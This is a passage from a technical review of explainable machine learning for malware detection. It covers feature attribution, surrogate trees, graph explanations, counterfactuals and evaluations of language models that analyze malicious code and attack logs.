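*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) found that static models still seemed able to detect real malware protected with off-the-shelf packers, though newer packers could target such models. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020), this requires that the packers not be too novel and that the training data represent them properly. A maintainer can therefore reduce the problem by training on both malicious and benign packed files.

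Mohammed and Zhang conclude more broadly that 85–90% of the important features were unrelated to malicious behaviour. This figure depends on how they classified the features. They count short sequences of processor instructions as behavioural, and these make up 13 of the 45 entries (29%) in the top-three lists they publish for three of the mixes. That is higher than the 10–15% their conclusion implies, which may be because the conclusion also covers features outside these lists.

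They also count certificate patterns as artifacts, which is debatable. A developer normally has to prove their identity to an authority to get a certificate, so a valid signature is some evidence that a program is legitimate. But the classifier uses a pattern that shows only that the file contains certificate data. An attacker could produce the same pattern by copying that data from another program, even though the signature would be invalid.

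Their claim that other models and datasets show the same problem has weaker support. They repeated the experiments with XGBoost, a classifier made of many decision trees, and found similar features. But for the first mix, the five importance scores they list for XGBoost match TabNet's to three decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

On EMBER, another collection of Windows files, a single feature had an importance of 1.0 in two of the three runs, but the feature was different each time. Mohammed and Zhang infer that the classifier depends on a single feature. However, the importance scores in a decision tree add up to 1, so a tree that uses only one feature gives it a score of 1.0 no matter how badly the tree imitates the detector. Mohammed and Zhang do not report the fidelity of their trees, so the result may reflect a fault in the explanation rather than the detector.

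### What a readable tree can leave out

The invented Android detector shows how a surrogate can look accurate and still hide a problem. Its five features can be present or absent in 32 combinations. A tree with the single question "Does the app have permission to send text messages?" gives the same verdict as the detector for 26 of them, or 81%. A maintainer who read this tree would see one sensible reason for the verdicts, but not that the detector also gives weight to the advertising library. For some apps, the library decides the verdict. An app with only the texting permission and the library scores 0.3 and is flagged, but without the library it would score −0.3 and pass.

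A tree can agree with a detector on every example in a dataset and still miss some of what the detector uses. Jacobs and colleagues tested this with the VPN network by altering the three bytes in the tree's questions. If the network had used only those bytes, it would have misclassified all the VPN traffic, but its F1 score stayed at 0.955 because it could use other bytes near the start of the recording. The score fell to 0.398 only when the researchers altered the first 128 bytes. The tree had correctly identified the kind of shortcut the network used but greatly understated how many there were.

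*How do I fool you?* (2019) proves mathematically that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead people about whether to trust a model. This can happen when acceptable features contain enough information to reconstruct an unacceptable one. In a malware detector, the number of imported functions and the size of each section might together reveal that a file is packed. An explanation that lists only those two features would look reasonable, and the maintainer might not realise that the detector was recognising packing.

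### An expert and an unfamiliar feature

Because these tools depend on human judgement, an audit can also fail if the expert's expectations are wrong. Bhusal and colleagues trained a PDF malware detector with an accuracy of 99.6% and used eight explanation methods to list its ten most relevant features. They showed the lists to a security expert with more than ten years' experience. The expert would use only methods, such as integrated gradients, whose top features concerned the positions of images in the file.

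This rule would be risky in an audit. Artifacts are often features that an expert does not expect, so discarding surprising lists could remove the evidence of a fault. The expert's expectations also differed from the researchers'. One rejected method, LIME, ranked the number of JavaScript elements first, and Bhusal and colleagues regard that feature as a key sign of a malicious PDF. Integrated gradients left JavaScript out of its top ten.

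The expert was more open-minded about one unexpected feature, "author_dot", which was listed by SHAP, the general form of the TreeSHAP method. The name suggests that the feature concerns dots in the document's author field. The expert had never considered this a sign of malware but found it interesting, and asked for a verbal explanation and real examples where the feature had helped.

The feature could be an artifact of where the researchers collected the files. It could also be a trace of a tool that attackers use to generate malicious PDFs, in which case it would be useful until they changed the tool. The maintainer could start by looking at examples, as the expert requested, and then check whether the feature still separates the classes in files from other sources. A conversation with one expert cannot show how often experts reject valid features, but it suggests that an audit needs a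 category for unfamiliar features that are still unexplained.

### Tests on new and later files

To find out whether a suspected artifact matters, the maintainer has to test the detector on files in which the artifact no longer predicts the label. Jacobs and colleagues did this with a classifier for Heartbleed, an attack that makes a vulnerable server leak data from its memory. The classifier had a perfect F1 score on the original data. Its tree showed that it relied on the size of the server's responses, and further checks pointed to timing. In the original recordings, the attacker never closed the connection between messages. The researchers generated 1,000 new attacks that did close it, and the classifier missed them all.

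For malware, an important version of this test trains the detector on older files and evaluates it on newer ones. A random split is not enough, because it can put newer files in the training set and older ones in the test set. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) adds that a dataset from a single point in time cannot show how a detector's performance changes over time, however researchers split it.

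The loss of accuracy varies widely. *Moirae* (2026) tested Android detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. One detector's accuracy fell from 92% on apps from 2017 to 62% on apps from 2021. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 score of a Windows model based on EMBER features fell less, from 0.948 to 0.905 over about 18 months. The platforms, datasets and time spans differ, so these results do not give a general rate of decline, and a maintainer needs to measure the rate for each detector.

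A single test on later data can also mislead. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two Android datasets that cover the same years and follow the accepted rules for realistic testing. All five detectors scored higher on the same dataset. The datasets differed in how they dated apps, which app markets they drew on, and how many antivirus scanners had to flag an app before it counted as malware (15 in one, four in the other). A high threshold may leave mostly malware that is easy to detect. Chow and colleagues also warn of "temporal luck", where one choice of training and test periods favours a detector by chance. A maintainer should therefore test several periods and use more than one source of files.

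Explanations cannot replace these tests. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) examined whether changes in the features a readable model relies on predicted changes in its accuracy in the next period. The average correlation was only about 0.2, and it varied widely between malware families. A maintainer who watched only the explanations would often miss a decline in accuracy or expect one that didn't happen.

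Explanations are more useful for finding out why a detector failed a test. Its accuracy may fall because it relied on an artifact or because malware has changed, and the two problems need different remedies. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) measures how many of the features that indicate malware or benign software in the training data still do so in later files, which could help identify the cause. If certificate patterns stopped indicating benign software, for example, the maintainer would know to investigate them.

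Fixing one shortcut may expose another. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes a team that used TRUSTEE to find a shortcut in a network-security model, collected new data without it and retrained the model. The new model relied on a second shortcut, so the team repeated the process. The third model showed no obvious shortcuts, but the team could not rule out other biases.

### Who should run the audit

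The model maintainer is usually best placed to run the audit because they have the training data and the model's parameters, can retrain the detector without a suspicious feature, and can collect better files. Warnecke and colleagues note that an outside auditor of a proprietary product usually has only its inputs and outputs. TRUSTEE can work from these alone, but outsiders without the vendor's training data have to supply their own files and may miss artifacts that those files do not contain.

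The maintainer also needs a reverse engineer to work out why a string like "QQSV" is in a file. Ideally, a third person should choose the later test files. A maintainer who selected the training data may unknowingly repeat the same choices in the test data, and the test would then fail to reveal the artifact.

An audit applies only to the version of the detector the team examined. Go and Lee (2018), in *Toward Trustworthy Deep Learning in Security*, retrained models with the same data and settings and found that the retrained models could give the same answers while focusing on significantly different parts of many samples. The maintainer should therefore repeat the audit after each retraining, even if the test score has not changed.

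An organisation that buys its detector can still test it by packing copies of harmless programs it already uses, scanning both versions and counting how many verdicts change from benign to malicious. Triagers can help by recording what false alarms have in common, such as a packer or a missing signature, so that the maintainer knows what to investigate.

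## Does an explanation reveal what makes a file harmful?

An audit can show what a detector responds to, such as a string left by a compiler, but an analyst who has to contain an infection needs to know what the file does. These can differ because a harmless feature can raise the score, and a program can do damage through code that the detector ignores.

### Three questions about cause

In malware work, causal insight covers three separate questions: what made the detector flag the file, what in the program does harm, and how the attack happened, including who sent the file and how it came to run.

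Feature attribution addresses only the question about the detector. In the invented Android detector, deleting the texting permission from the app's feature list lowers the score from 1.1 to −0.1 and flips the verdict. Deleting the advertising library instead lowers the score only to 0.5, which leaves the verdict unchanged. These small experiments on the model show that the permission decided this verdict and the library only contributed to it.

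Explanations do not establish what makes a file harmful. The library raises the score but plays no part in a premium-rate texting scam. Deleting both the library and the permission to read phone details lowers the score to −0.2, so the app passes as benign but can still send its texts. The two deletions are a correct counterfactual explanation of the verdict and also a way to evade the detector.

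The texting permission seems to explain the harm better, because the scam cannot work without it. But the analyst has to know how the scam works to see this, because the permission's weight of +1.2 is the same in a legitimate messaging app.

In their survey, Saqib, Mahdavifar and colleagues make a related distinction between low-level explanations, which name characteristics of the file, and high-level ones, which name malicious activities. Even the high-level explanations concern what contributed to the verdict. Shokouhinejad and colleagues do not separate the reasons for a verdict from what makes a file harmful when they write in their malware survey that explanations help analysts "validate model outputs, understand attack vectors, and design proper mitigation strategies". Analysts need to know about the model to validate its outputs, but understanding an attack vector requires knowledge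 of events outside the file.

If two employees install identical copies of the app, one from a link in a text message and the other from an unofficial app store, both copies get the same explanation. The incident responder needs message logs and download records to find out how each employee got the app.

### Features that always occur together

Attribution only partly answers even the question about the detector, because features overlap. Suppose every app in the training data either has both the texting permission and a call to the function that sends texts, or has neither. A detector with a weight of 1.2 on the permission and 0 on the call would give the same verdicts on that data as one with 0.6 on each, or with 2.0 and −0.8. The data cannot determine which weights are right, so the choice depends on technical details of the training procedure.

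The analyst's list depends on that choice. With 0.6 on each feature, the permission to read phone details moves to the top of the list at +0.7. Deleting only the texting permission now leaves a score of 0.5, and the app stays flagged. An analyst would conclude that the verdict does not depend on the texting permission, although the detector treats every app in the training data exactly as before.

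Even when the weights stay fixed, SHAP can split the credit differently depending on how it fills in missing features. It averages over combinations of features, so it has to supply values for the ones each combination leaves out. *Interventional* SHAP takes these values from other files, regardless of the features it keeps. *Conditional* SHAP uses values typical of files that share the kept features.

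Suppose 10% of apps have both the permission and the call, and the rest have neither. In the detector that puts 1.2 on the permission and ignores the call, having the permission adds 1.2 − 0.12 = 1.08 to an app's score compared with the average app. Interventional SHAP gives all of this to the permission. Conditional SHAP gives 0.54 to each feature, because knowing that an app makes the call is enough to know that it has the permission.

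*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) proves that, in general, if m features carry exactly the same information and the model uses only one of them, conditional SHAP gives each feature 1/m of the credit. An unused feature can also get credit when it is less closely associated with the one the model uses. Suppose the detector ignores the permission to receive texts, but half the apps that request it also request permission to send them. If these are the only two related features, the unused permission gets ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) = 0.24. If the two permissions seldom occurred together in the dataset, its credit would be negative, even though the detector had not changed.

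Mohseni and colleagues also added exact copies of features to a dataset of Windows files. With one kind of tree-based detector, the total attribution of 20 original features fell by 49.5%, from 4.08 to 2.06, while accuracy stayed the same. With another, attribution fell by an average of 37.9% over 100 settings, but some groups of features lost more than 80% and others gained.

They describe the detectors as fixed and attribute the shift to SHAP. However, they explain the uneven results by how the trees chose between identical copies, which suggests that the retrained trees used the copies. Part of the shift may therefore come from SHAP accurately describing a slightly different model. Either way, a small attribution may only mean that the detector has the same evidence in several forms. Adding up the attributions of related features reduces this problem. In the example, the pair gets 1.08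 under both rules.

### Sufficient and necessary parts of a program

Some detectors read a program as a graph instead of a list of features. In a control-flow graph, each node is a block of instructions that run one after another, and each edge is a possible jump from one block to the next. A graph neural network represents each block as a list of numbers, updates that list several times using the lists of neighbouring blocks, and combines all the lists into one score. The explanation is a subgraph, a selection of blocks and jumps.

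A *factual* explanation is a part of the graph that is sufficient for the verdict, so the detector reaches the same verdict when given only that part. A *counterfactual* explanation is a necessary part, so removing it changes the verdict. The same distinction applies to sets of features in the invented detector.

| Features selected | Score with only these features | Score without them |
|---|---|---|
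| Texting permission | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Phone details, advertising library | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Texting permission, phone details | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Texting permission, advertising library | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| Texting permission, server address | +0.2 | −0.6 |

The texting permission is necessary but not sufficient, since an app with only that permission scores −0.3 and passes. A method that looks only for a necessary set could stop at this permission and miss the rest of the evidence, while one that looks only for a sufficient set could return all five features, which reproduces the verdict without explaining it.

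Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, propose a method called CF² that seeks both properties. If G is the whole graph, Gₛ the selected part and f the detector's verdict, CF² looks for the smallest Gₛ such that

f(Gₛ) = f(G) and f(G − Gₛ) ≠ f(G).

Trying every possible selection would take too long, so CF² gives each edge an adjustable weight. It penalises the total weight and any failure to meet the two conditions, then keeps the edges whose weight exceeds 0.5.

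In the table, three pairs of features meet both conditions, and one pair includes the advertising library. The conditions do not favour the other two pairs, so a method could satisfy both conditions and still return a harmless component as half of its explanation.

Tan and colleagues did not test CF² on malware, but in one experiment they measured how far the basis for a model's predictions differed from the real cause. They trained a network to recognise molecules that cause genetic mutations. In their data, the cause was a known chemical structure, a benzene ring with a nitro group attached, so they could check which of the edges selected by CF² belonged to it.

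| Method | Selected part is sufficient | Selected part is necessary | Selected edges that belong to the real cause | Real cause's edges that were selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer (factual) | 97% | 72% | 60% | 85% |
| CF-GNNExplainer (counterfactual) | 7% | 96% | 66% | 39% |
| CF² | 100% | 97% | 65% | 89% |

Judged against the model's predictions, the CF² explanations were almost perfect, but about a third of the edges they contained had nothing to do with the chemical structure that caused the mutations. The test conditions were also unusually favourable, because Tan and colleagues kept only molecules whose label matched the presence of that structure and dropped 1,953 mutation-causing molecules that lacked it. Malware has no single structure of this kind, and researchers seldom know exactly which blocks of a program are malicious.

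Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, applied similar tests to control-flow graphs. Their detector was about 95% accurate on a collection of 2,146 malicious and 510 benign programs. They measured how far the detector's score fell when they removed the selected subgraph, and how close it stayed to the original score when they kept only that subgraph.

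One study found that the edges an explainer ranks highest often form disconnected fragments, whereas the detector had learned from connected graphs. The researchers therefore started from the most important edge and added only edges that touched the growing subgraph. For one explainer, this nearly doubled the detector's accuracy on the selected subgraphs. A connected piece of code is also easier for a reverse engineer to read.

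All of these tests rely on the detector, and none compares the subgraph with code that a person has identified as malicious. The benign programs came from a different collection than the malicious ones, so a subgraph could pass every test by capturing a difference between the collections. *A Research and Development Portfolio of GNN Centric Malware Detection* (2025) describes a later step that stores explanatory subgraphs as trusted examples of malicious or benign code. This step first checks the subgraphs against the classifier, so the classifier's mistakes can become trusted examples.

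### Counterfactuals that describe no working program

Deleting a feature from a detector's input can leave an input that no working program could produce, though the detector will still score it. For example, some Windows detectors use a byte histogram, which records the share of the file that each byte value makes up. One share can't change without shifting all the others. Similarly, deleting an edge from a control-flow graph can leave a jump instruction with no destination.

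Interventional SHAP routinely creates inputs that combine one file's header with another file's imports. Mohseni and colleagues prove that these mixtures follow a different distribution from real files if groups of features depend on each other, and they found such dependence in three Windows datasets. The explanation therefore partly reflects how the detector behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The proof does not show that every mixture is impossible, and some may well resemble real programs.

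Android permissions are easier to change, but mostly by adding them. Lu and Thing (2022) point out in *PhilaeX* that malware authors usually disguise an app this way. Adding an unused permission leaves the app working, whereas removing a needed one can break it. A permission is also either present or absent, so methods that rely on slight random changes to feature values are a poor fit.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) sets three conditions for a useful counterfactual. The model's verdict must change, the correct answer must change too, and the altered program must look like code someone could plausibly have written. If the verdict changes but the correct answer does not, the alteration has only caused the model to make an error. For example, deleting the library and the phone-details permission from the texting scam changes the verdict,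 but the app is still malicious.

Software can check whether the verdict has changed, and it can favour plausible code. Cito and colleagues favour plausible code by using a language model to propose replacements for parts of the original. Software cannot enforce the condition about the correct answer, because the correct answer is what the detector is meant to estimate. Cito and colleagues argue that an accurate model will usually meet this condition anyway, as long as the altered code resembles the training data. That argument is weaker for malware, because malware writers search for changes that the detector gets wrong.

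Even a counterfactual that makes no sense can help an analyst spot a wrong verdict. If the model is usually right on realistic code, but a change that should not affect the correct answer flips its verdict, that is a hint that the original verdict was wrong. Cito and colleagues showed three engineers and researchers at Facebook counterfactuals for 30 predictions about code changes, and the participants correctly judged whether the prediction was right in 26 cases. Nobody judged the predictions without counterfactuals, so the study does not show how much they helped. In malware triage, a similar hint would be a verdict that flips when the file's advertising library is removed.

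Researchers can also build known dependencies into the search for counterfactuals. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2025) does this for security in email marketing. A similar method for malware could rule out impossible files, but a realistic file that the detector classifies as benign may still be malicious.

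### Does changing the named features change the verdict?

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, tested whether explanations of Android malware verdicts name features that matter to the detector. They combined five malware collections with 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and described each app by 295 features, mostly Android function calls and permissions. For each dataset, they trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and explained its verdicts with five methods.

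They reversed the values of the top features in each explanation, so that a feature listed as present became absent and vice versa, and ran the detector again. They call the share of apps whose verdict changed the method's effectiveness. LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the detector's outputs on altered copies of the app, was the most effective. On the oldest dataset, reversing its top five features changed 71% of verdicts, and reversing more features changed nearly all of them.

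Fan and colleagues also recorded which features they had reversed by the time a verdict changed. For each method, the table shows the feature they reversed most often and the share of malware samples in which they reversed it.

| Method | Malware from 2011–2012 | Malware from 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Read the SIM card's subscriber number: 71% | Read phone details: 97% |
| LORE | Read the phone number: 14% | Read phone details: 57% |
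| Anchor | Read text messages: 26% | Read phone details: 30% |
| SHAP | Read text messages: 17% | Read the device's identifier: 36% |
| LEMNA | Read text messages: 3% | Read phone details: 39% |

For malware detection overall, they ranked LIME first, then LORE, then Anchor and SHAP about equally, and LEMNA last. The methods also gave conflicting explanations for individual apps. For one flagged app, the permission to read text messages counted towards the malicious verdict in LIME's explanation but against it in SHAP's, although both were explaining the same classifier.

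This is good evidence about what the detector uses but weaker evidence about the apps, because Fan and colleagues changed only the feature lists and never rebuilt an app to see whether it still ran or still did harm. One of LIME's frequent features was addView, a function that adds an element to the screen, which was among the features reversed for 36% of the malware in the oldest dataset. Ordinary apps call addView all the time, so it is a real example similar to the invented advertising library, although some of these verdicts might have changed without reversing it.

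Fan and colleagues also compared the features LIME selected with human descriptions of three malware families and found a good match. Apps in the FakeInst family, for example, pose as installers and send texts to premium-rate numbers, and LIME's features included sending texts and installing packages. But the 295 features came from scientific papers that had already linked them to malware, so almost any selection would have looked fairly sensible. The researchers had also removed the code of common advertising libraries. These two choices gave the detector little chance to learn shortcuts unrelated to the harm.

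Lu and Thing used a stricter check. They took malware altered to evade detection, for which they knew the features the alteration had activated, and looked at whether explanations of the detector's verdicts ranked those features near the top. Their own method did so more often than LIME or SHAP. Knowing the right answer in advance makes this a better test of fidelity, but it still tests whether an explanation identifies what caused the verdict, rather than what makes the file harmful.

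### Evidence about the program itself

To support a claim about harm, an analyst must examine the program. In the texting scam, a reverse engineer can find the instruction that sends a message and trace what triggers it and where the phone number comes from. A sandbox can record the message being sent. The analyst can then run the app again with the permission denied or the server blocked. If the harmful behaviour stops, the analyst has evidence of what causes it in the app, which deleting an entry from the detector's feature list could not provide.

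Code can contain functions that never run, and a sandbox can miss behaviour that starts only on a certain date or after a command from the attacker. Neither shows whether the phone's owner agreed to pay for the texts, and the same instruction is harmless in an app whose users agreed to pay.

With annotated malicious functions, researchers could score explanations against the program instead of the detector, as Tan and colleagues did with molecules. Such annotations are scarce because they take a lot of expert work. Fan and colleagues also consider the work error-prone, since even experts cannot identify every malicious behaviour in a sample. Most datasets describe behaviour only for a whole family, and two members of a family can behave differently.

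Language models that read the code address what makes a file harmful more directly than attribution does, but they overinterpret ordinary features. In one example from *Is "Knowing It's Malicious Enough?"* (2025), a model analyzing a benign app misidentified WorkManager, Android's standard tool for scheduling background tasks, as a channel for an attacker's commands.

*Malaika* (2026) compares two systems of this kind on one sample of the GolfSpy spyware. Both correctly identified eight behaviours. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also reported nine that the checkers counted as wrong. Malaika, which starts from suspicious pieces of code and reviews each claim before reporting it, reported three such behaviours. Many of Claude Code's errors began with real evidence. For example, it read an ordinary dangerous permission as an attempt to gain administrator rights. Some of the behaviours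 counted as wrong were in the code but missing from the description of the malware family, so the count partly reflects how coarse that description was.

A maintainer can therefore realistically aim to learn what causes the detector's decisions, provided they treat related features as a group and test changes that a real file could undergo. For a reverse engineer, an attribution or subgraph is at most a suggestion of where to look first. An incident responder should not expect these methods to show how the attacker got in.

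An analyst writing up an alert can use an explanation as evidence that the detector's verdict depended on the app's permission to send texts. But before writing that the app texts premium numbers, the analyst needs the relevant code or a sandbox record.

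## What makes an explanation informative enough to act on?

Even when a feature attribution describes the detector accurately, it seldom leads an analyst to the malicious code, because detectors compute with bytes, instructions and counts, while analysts reason about what a program does. Researchers call this the semantic gap. Some try to close it by grouping the detector's features or describing them in words. Others have a language model analyze the file without using the detector.

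### Ten instructions out of 28,245

An explanation can accurately identify what drove a detector's verdict and still give an analyst nothing to act on. In *FINER*, He, Lou and colleagues (2023) give an example using DAMD, an Android malware detector that reads an app as a sequence of opcodes, the names of its low-level instructions. DAMD classified an app with 28,245 opcodes as malware with 100% confidence. When they used LIME to explain the verdict, the ten most influential opcodes were scattered through the sequence. Instructions that copy a value or call a function occur in every app, so an analyst who looked up all ten would still not know what this one did, even if the list were perfectly accurate.

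Drebin's features are easier to read because its designers chose properties that already mean something to a person, such as permissions. But extracting these features discards other information, and as He and colleagues point out, an attribution method cannot recover that information because the method examines only the model and its input. For example, the invented Android detector stores the texting permission as a one or a zero, so no explanation of its verdicts can name the phone number that the app texts.

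The same loss affects EMBER, whose features many Windows detectors use. Gravereaux and Islam (2025), in *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation*, list its 2,381 features by group. The 104 string features summarise the text inside a file, such as the number of strings and their average length. An explanation can show that the strings raised the score, but not which string did. Another 1,280 features describe the functions the program imports. EMBER compresses such lists by hashing, so unrelated names can share one number. An analyst who still has the file can repeat the hashing to see which of its imports produced an influential number. The explanation doesn't include this step, so the tool's developers have to build it.

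He and colleagues therefore prefer detectors that keep raw elements of the code, because an explanation can then point to a place in the program. This suits a reverse engineer, but a triager may learn more from the line "App may send text messages" than from the address of a function. The developers' choice of features partly determines which readers an explanation can help.

### Grouping instructions into functions

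FINER, a tool by He and colleagues, explains verdicts in terms of functions, which are blocks of code that perform one task and that other code can call. Functions are a natural unit for reverse engineers. The analyst supplies a tool that finds where each function begins and ends, and FINER scores each function. With methods such as LIME, it replaces entire functions, instead of single features, with code from harmless programs. With methods that use the network's internal parameters, it adds up the sizes of the attributions inside each function.

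FINER combines several attribution methods and gives more weight to those that do better on the program at hand. For each method, it replaces the k highest-ranked functions and measures the fall in the detector's score,

drop = f(x) − f(x′),

where x is the program and x′ is the altered version. If three methods produced drops of 0.12, 0.06 and −0.03, FINER would set the negative one to zero and use weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

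It also retrains the detector, so that verdicts depend more on a few identifiable functions. During training, FINER computes an attribution for each file the detector flags and makes altered copies:

1. In a correctly flagged file, it replaces the highest-ranked functions with harmless code and labels the copy benign.
2. In another copy of that file, it keeps those functions, replaces the other code and labels the copy malicious.
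3. In a wrongly flagged file, it replaces either part and labels the copy benign.

FINER then trains the detector on the copies and the original files together. Nobody has to mark malicious functions by hand, which would be impractical for thousands of files. But if the attribution picks the wrong functions in step 1, a copy may still contain the malicious code, and the detector is trained to label that copy benign.

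Retraining raised the Windows detector's accuracy from 88.8% to 90.4% and left DAMD's at about 98%. The explanations also matched the detectors better. With integrated gradients, replacing the top 25 functions lowered the Windows detector's malware score by 0.10 before retraining and by 0.19 afterwards. Part of this gain arises because retraining rewards the detector for reacting to exactly this kind of replacement. The drop is still modest. To lower the scores by 0.5, He and colleagues had to replace about 350 functions in the Windows programs and about 1,000 in the Android apps. A list of 25 functions therefore gives an analyst places to start reading, but it leaves out much of what the verdict is based on.

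### Are the top functions the malicious ones?

He and colleagues could check this on three malware samples, Rbot, Pegasus and Carbanak, because security experts had marked the malicious functions in their 13 component files. They compared FINER with DeepReflect, an existing tool that looks for code unlike the ordinary code it was trained on and needs no malware labels. The measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious function ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over the 13 files, FINER scored 0.90, DeepReflect 0.78, and integrated gradients without FINER's changes 0.68.

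How much reading this saves depends on the file. One Pegasus file steals login passwords, and the two functions FINER ranked highest contained the main code for decrypting and copying them. A reverse engineer who started there would understand the file's purpose almost at once. In one Carbanak file, only one of the 107 functions was malicious, and FINER ranked it 11th, so an analyst working down the list would read ten harmless functions first. He and colleagues report that DeepReflect ranked the same function 41st, but the AUC of 0.96 they list for DeepReflect on this file would require a rank of about fifth. They may have swapped two entries in their table, but FINER would still be ahead on 11 of the 13 files if they had.

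Five experienced malware analysts also gave feedback. All of them expected highlighted functions to be more useful than highlighted opcodes, and they chose FINER's explanation over DeepReflect's every time. They said it could save more than 70% of the manual effort on some files, but nobody timed them with and without it. FINER changed both the detector and the combination of methods, so the comparison with plain integrated gradients doesn't show how much each change contributed to the gain. FINER also assumes that other tools have already unpacked the program, which is often the hard part.

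The analysts asked for the connections between functions, which no ranking contains. A function that reads passwords and a function that contacts a server are both worth examining, but the analyst has to know whether data passes from one to the other before reporting password theft.

### Putting features into words

XMal, an Android malware detector by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), tries to explain its verdicts in sentences. Its neural network classifies an app by its permissions and function calls. An attention mechanism learns how much weight to give each input and selects the features most related to the verdict. XMal then matches these features with descriptions of what they do and assembles a short text about the app's behaviour. Wu and colleagues found that these texts described malicious behaviour more accurately than the output of Drebin or LIME did.

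A sentence is easier to read than a list of features, but it can imply more than the features show. If an app has permission to read phone details and to send texts, a system of this kind might write that the app "collects phone details and sends them by text message". The permissions show only that the app is allowed to do each of these things. Whoever wrote the description added the link between them, and a triager cannot tell this from the sentence.

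An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines concepts and the relations between them. Švec, Balogh and colleagues built one for Windows malware, modelled on the structure of EMBER, so that a learning program can describe its findings in terms with fixed meanings. A hypothetical description would be "a program with a section that is both writable and executable". The learned descriptions are designed to be readable, but in a preliminary study they were less accurate than the best conventional detectors. An ontology also covers only what a dataset contains, so it cannot add a string or server address that the dataset left out.

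Gravereaux and Islam computed SHAP values for an EMBER detector, added them up by feature group, and trained a language model to describe the result. The model, TinyLlama, is very small, with 1.1 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,000 files and tested it on 50. The best version's texts scored 0.75 for similarity in meaning to the reference texts, where 1 is identical, but shared almost no exact word sequences with them.

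One of the printed examples, for a benign file, is more revealing than the scores. It mentions "Feature #655 (Header Info)", a label as obscure to an analyst as an opcode. It says the feature may indicate clean content, but also lists it among those that pushed the malware score up. A similarity score can easily miss this contradiction because most of the words are right. TinyLlama is a small model by current standards, and a stronger one would probably make fewer such mistakes. It still could not tell the analyst which string or import mattered, because the input did not include that information.

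### A report on the file is not an explanation of the verdict

TinyLlama received a detector's attributions and reworded them. Most newer systems instead give a language model the program's code, a sandbox record or system logs, and ask it what happened. Readers can easily confuse the two because both produce fluent paragraphs about a suspicious file, but only the reworded attributions describe the detector's verdict, while the newer systems' output is a fresh analysis of the file.

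Suppose a texting scam has only two of the invented detector's features, the texting permission and the advertising library. A language model that reads the code could write an excellent report on the premium-rate texts. That report would give the incident responder what they need, but the maintainer would not learn from it that the detector caught the scam only because of the advertising library.

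Reworded attributions and a fresh analysis also fail in different ways. Analysts can check the rewording against the original numbers and the fresh analysis against the code. If a tool mixes both in one paragraph without labels, analysts cannot tell which check applies. A product that shows a language model's report under the heading "Why was this file flagged?" makes this mistake unless the model received the detector's reasons.

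### How often are the reports right?

*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on the code of 370 malicious packages from PyPI, the public repository of Python software. The models had to identify what made each package malicious from a list of 47 indicators, such as "reverse shell" and "data exfiltration". Packages often contained eight or nine of these indicators.

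| What the response contained | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Every indicator, and no false ones | 0.3% |
| Every indicator, plus false ones | 2.1% |
| Some of the indicators, and no false ones | 16.2% |
| Some of the indicators, plus false ones | 73.9% |
| None of the indicators | 7.5% |

An analyst who receives the most common kind of response has to discard false claims and search for missing ones. However, the test is strict enough that answering "typosquatting" when the label is "combosquatting", a closely related way of imitating a package name, counts as both a false claim and a missing one. When Ryan and colleagues counted only seven broad categories, the F1 score, weighted by how common each label was, rose from 0.48 to 0.69. Some indicators also depend on facts outside the code, such as whether a package imitates a popular one. In one package, the label referred to inactive code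 while the model had identified a live command, so the model's answer was better.

Other mistakes would mislead an analyst. The models were right 86% of the time when they reported that a package runs shell commands, which is directly visible in the code, but only 16% of the time when they reported a "payload dropper", meaning code that fetches further malware. Ryan and colleagues attribute many such errors to ordinary download commands, which the models treated as malicious regardless of what was downloaded. An analyst therefore has more reason to trust a model's description of what code does than its account of the code's purpose.

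Ryan and colleagues advise using language models to flag packages for review but not to explain them. The advice on flagging rests on only 10 malicious and 93 benign packages, and about half of the tested settings produced more false alarms than correct detections. The advice against explanations may already be out of date. The study tested twelve open models with between 4 and 120 billion parameters and one proprietary model, GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Gemma 4, with about 31 billion parameters, was the best at naming indicators and scored 0.65, while the worst model scored 0.15. Because scores varied so widely, the average is a poor predictor of how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do, and none of those were tested.

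### Good explanations of correct answers

Incident responders work more with system logs than with single files. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuditBench, a test built from 51 scenarios of attacks and ordinary activity. Five language models had to judge whether an alert was real and find three kinds of attacker activity: spreading to other machines, keeping access to a machine, and stealing data.

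Anand and colleagues also had a language model score the explanations for correct detections from 1 to 5 against a record of what the attacker had done. The model raised the score for real attack steps and lowered it for irrelevant or contradictory details. Average scores ranged from 3.8 for judging alerts to 4.6 for spotting the spread to other machines. Two researchers rated 30 of the explanations, and the model's scores were within one point of theirs in 93% of cases.

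These marks leave out every case the model got wrong. Llama 4 Maverick scored a perfect 5 for explaining data theft, but it found only one of the five thefts in the logs the researchers recorded themselves. In the other set of logs, both Gemini 2.5 models flagged about 80% of the harmless segments as attacks, while GPT-5 flagged 8%.

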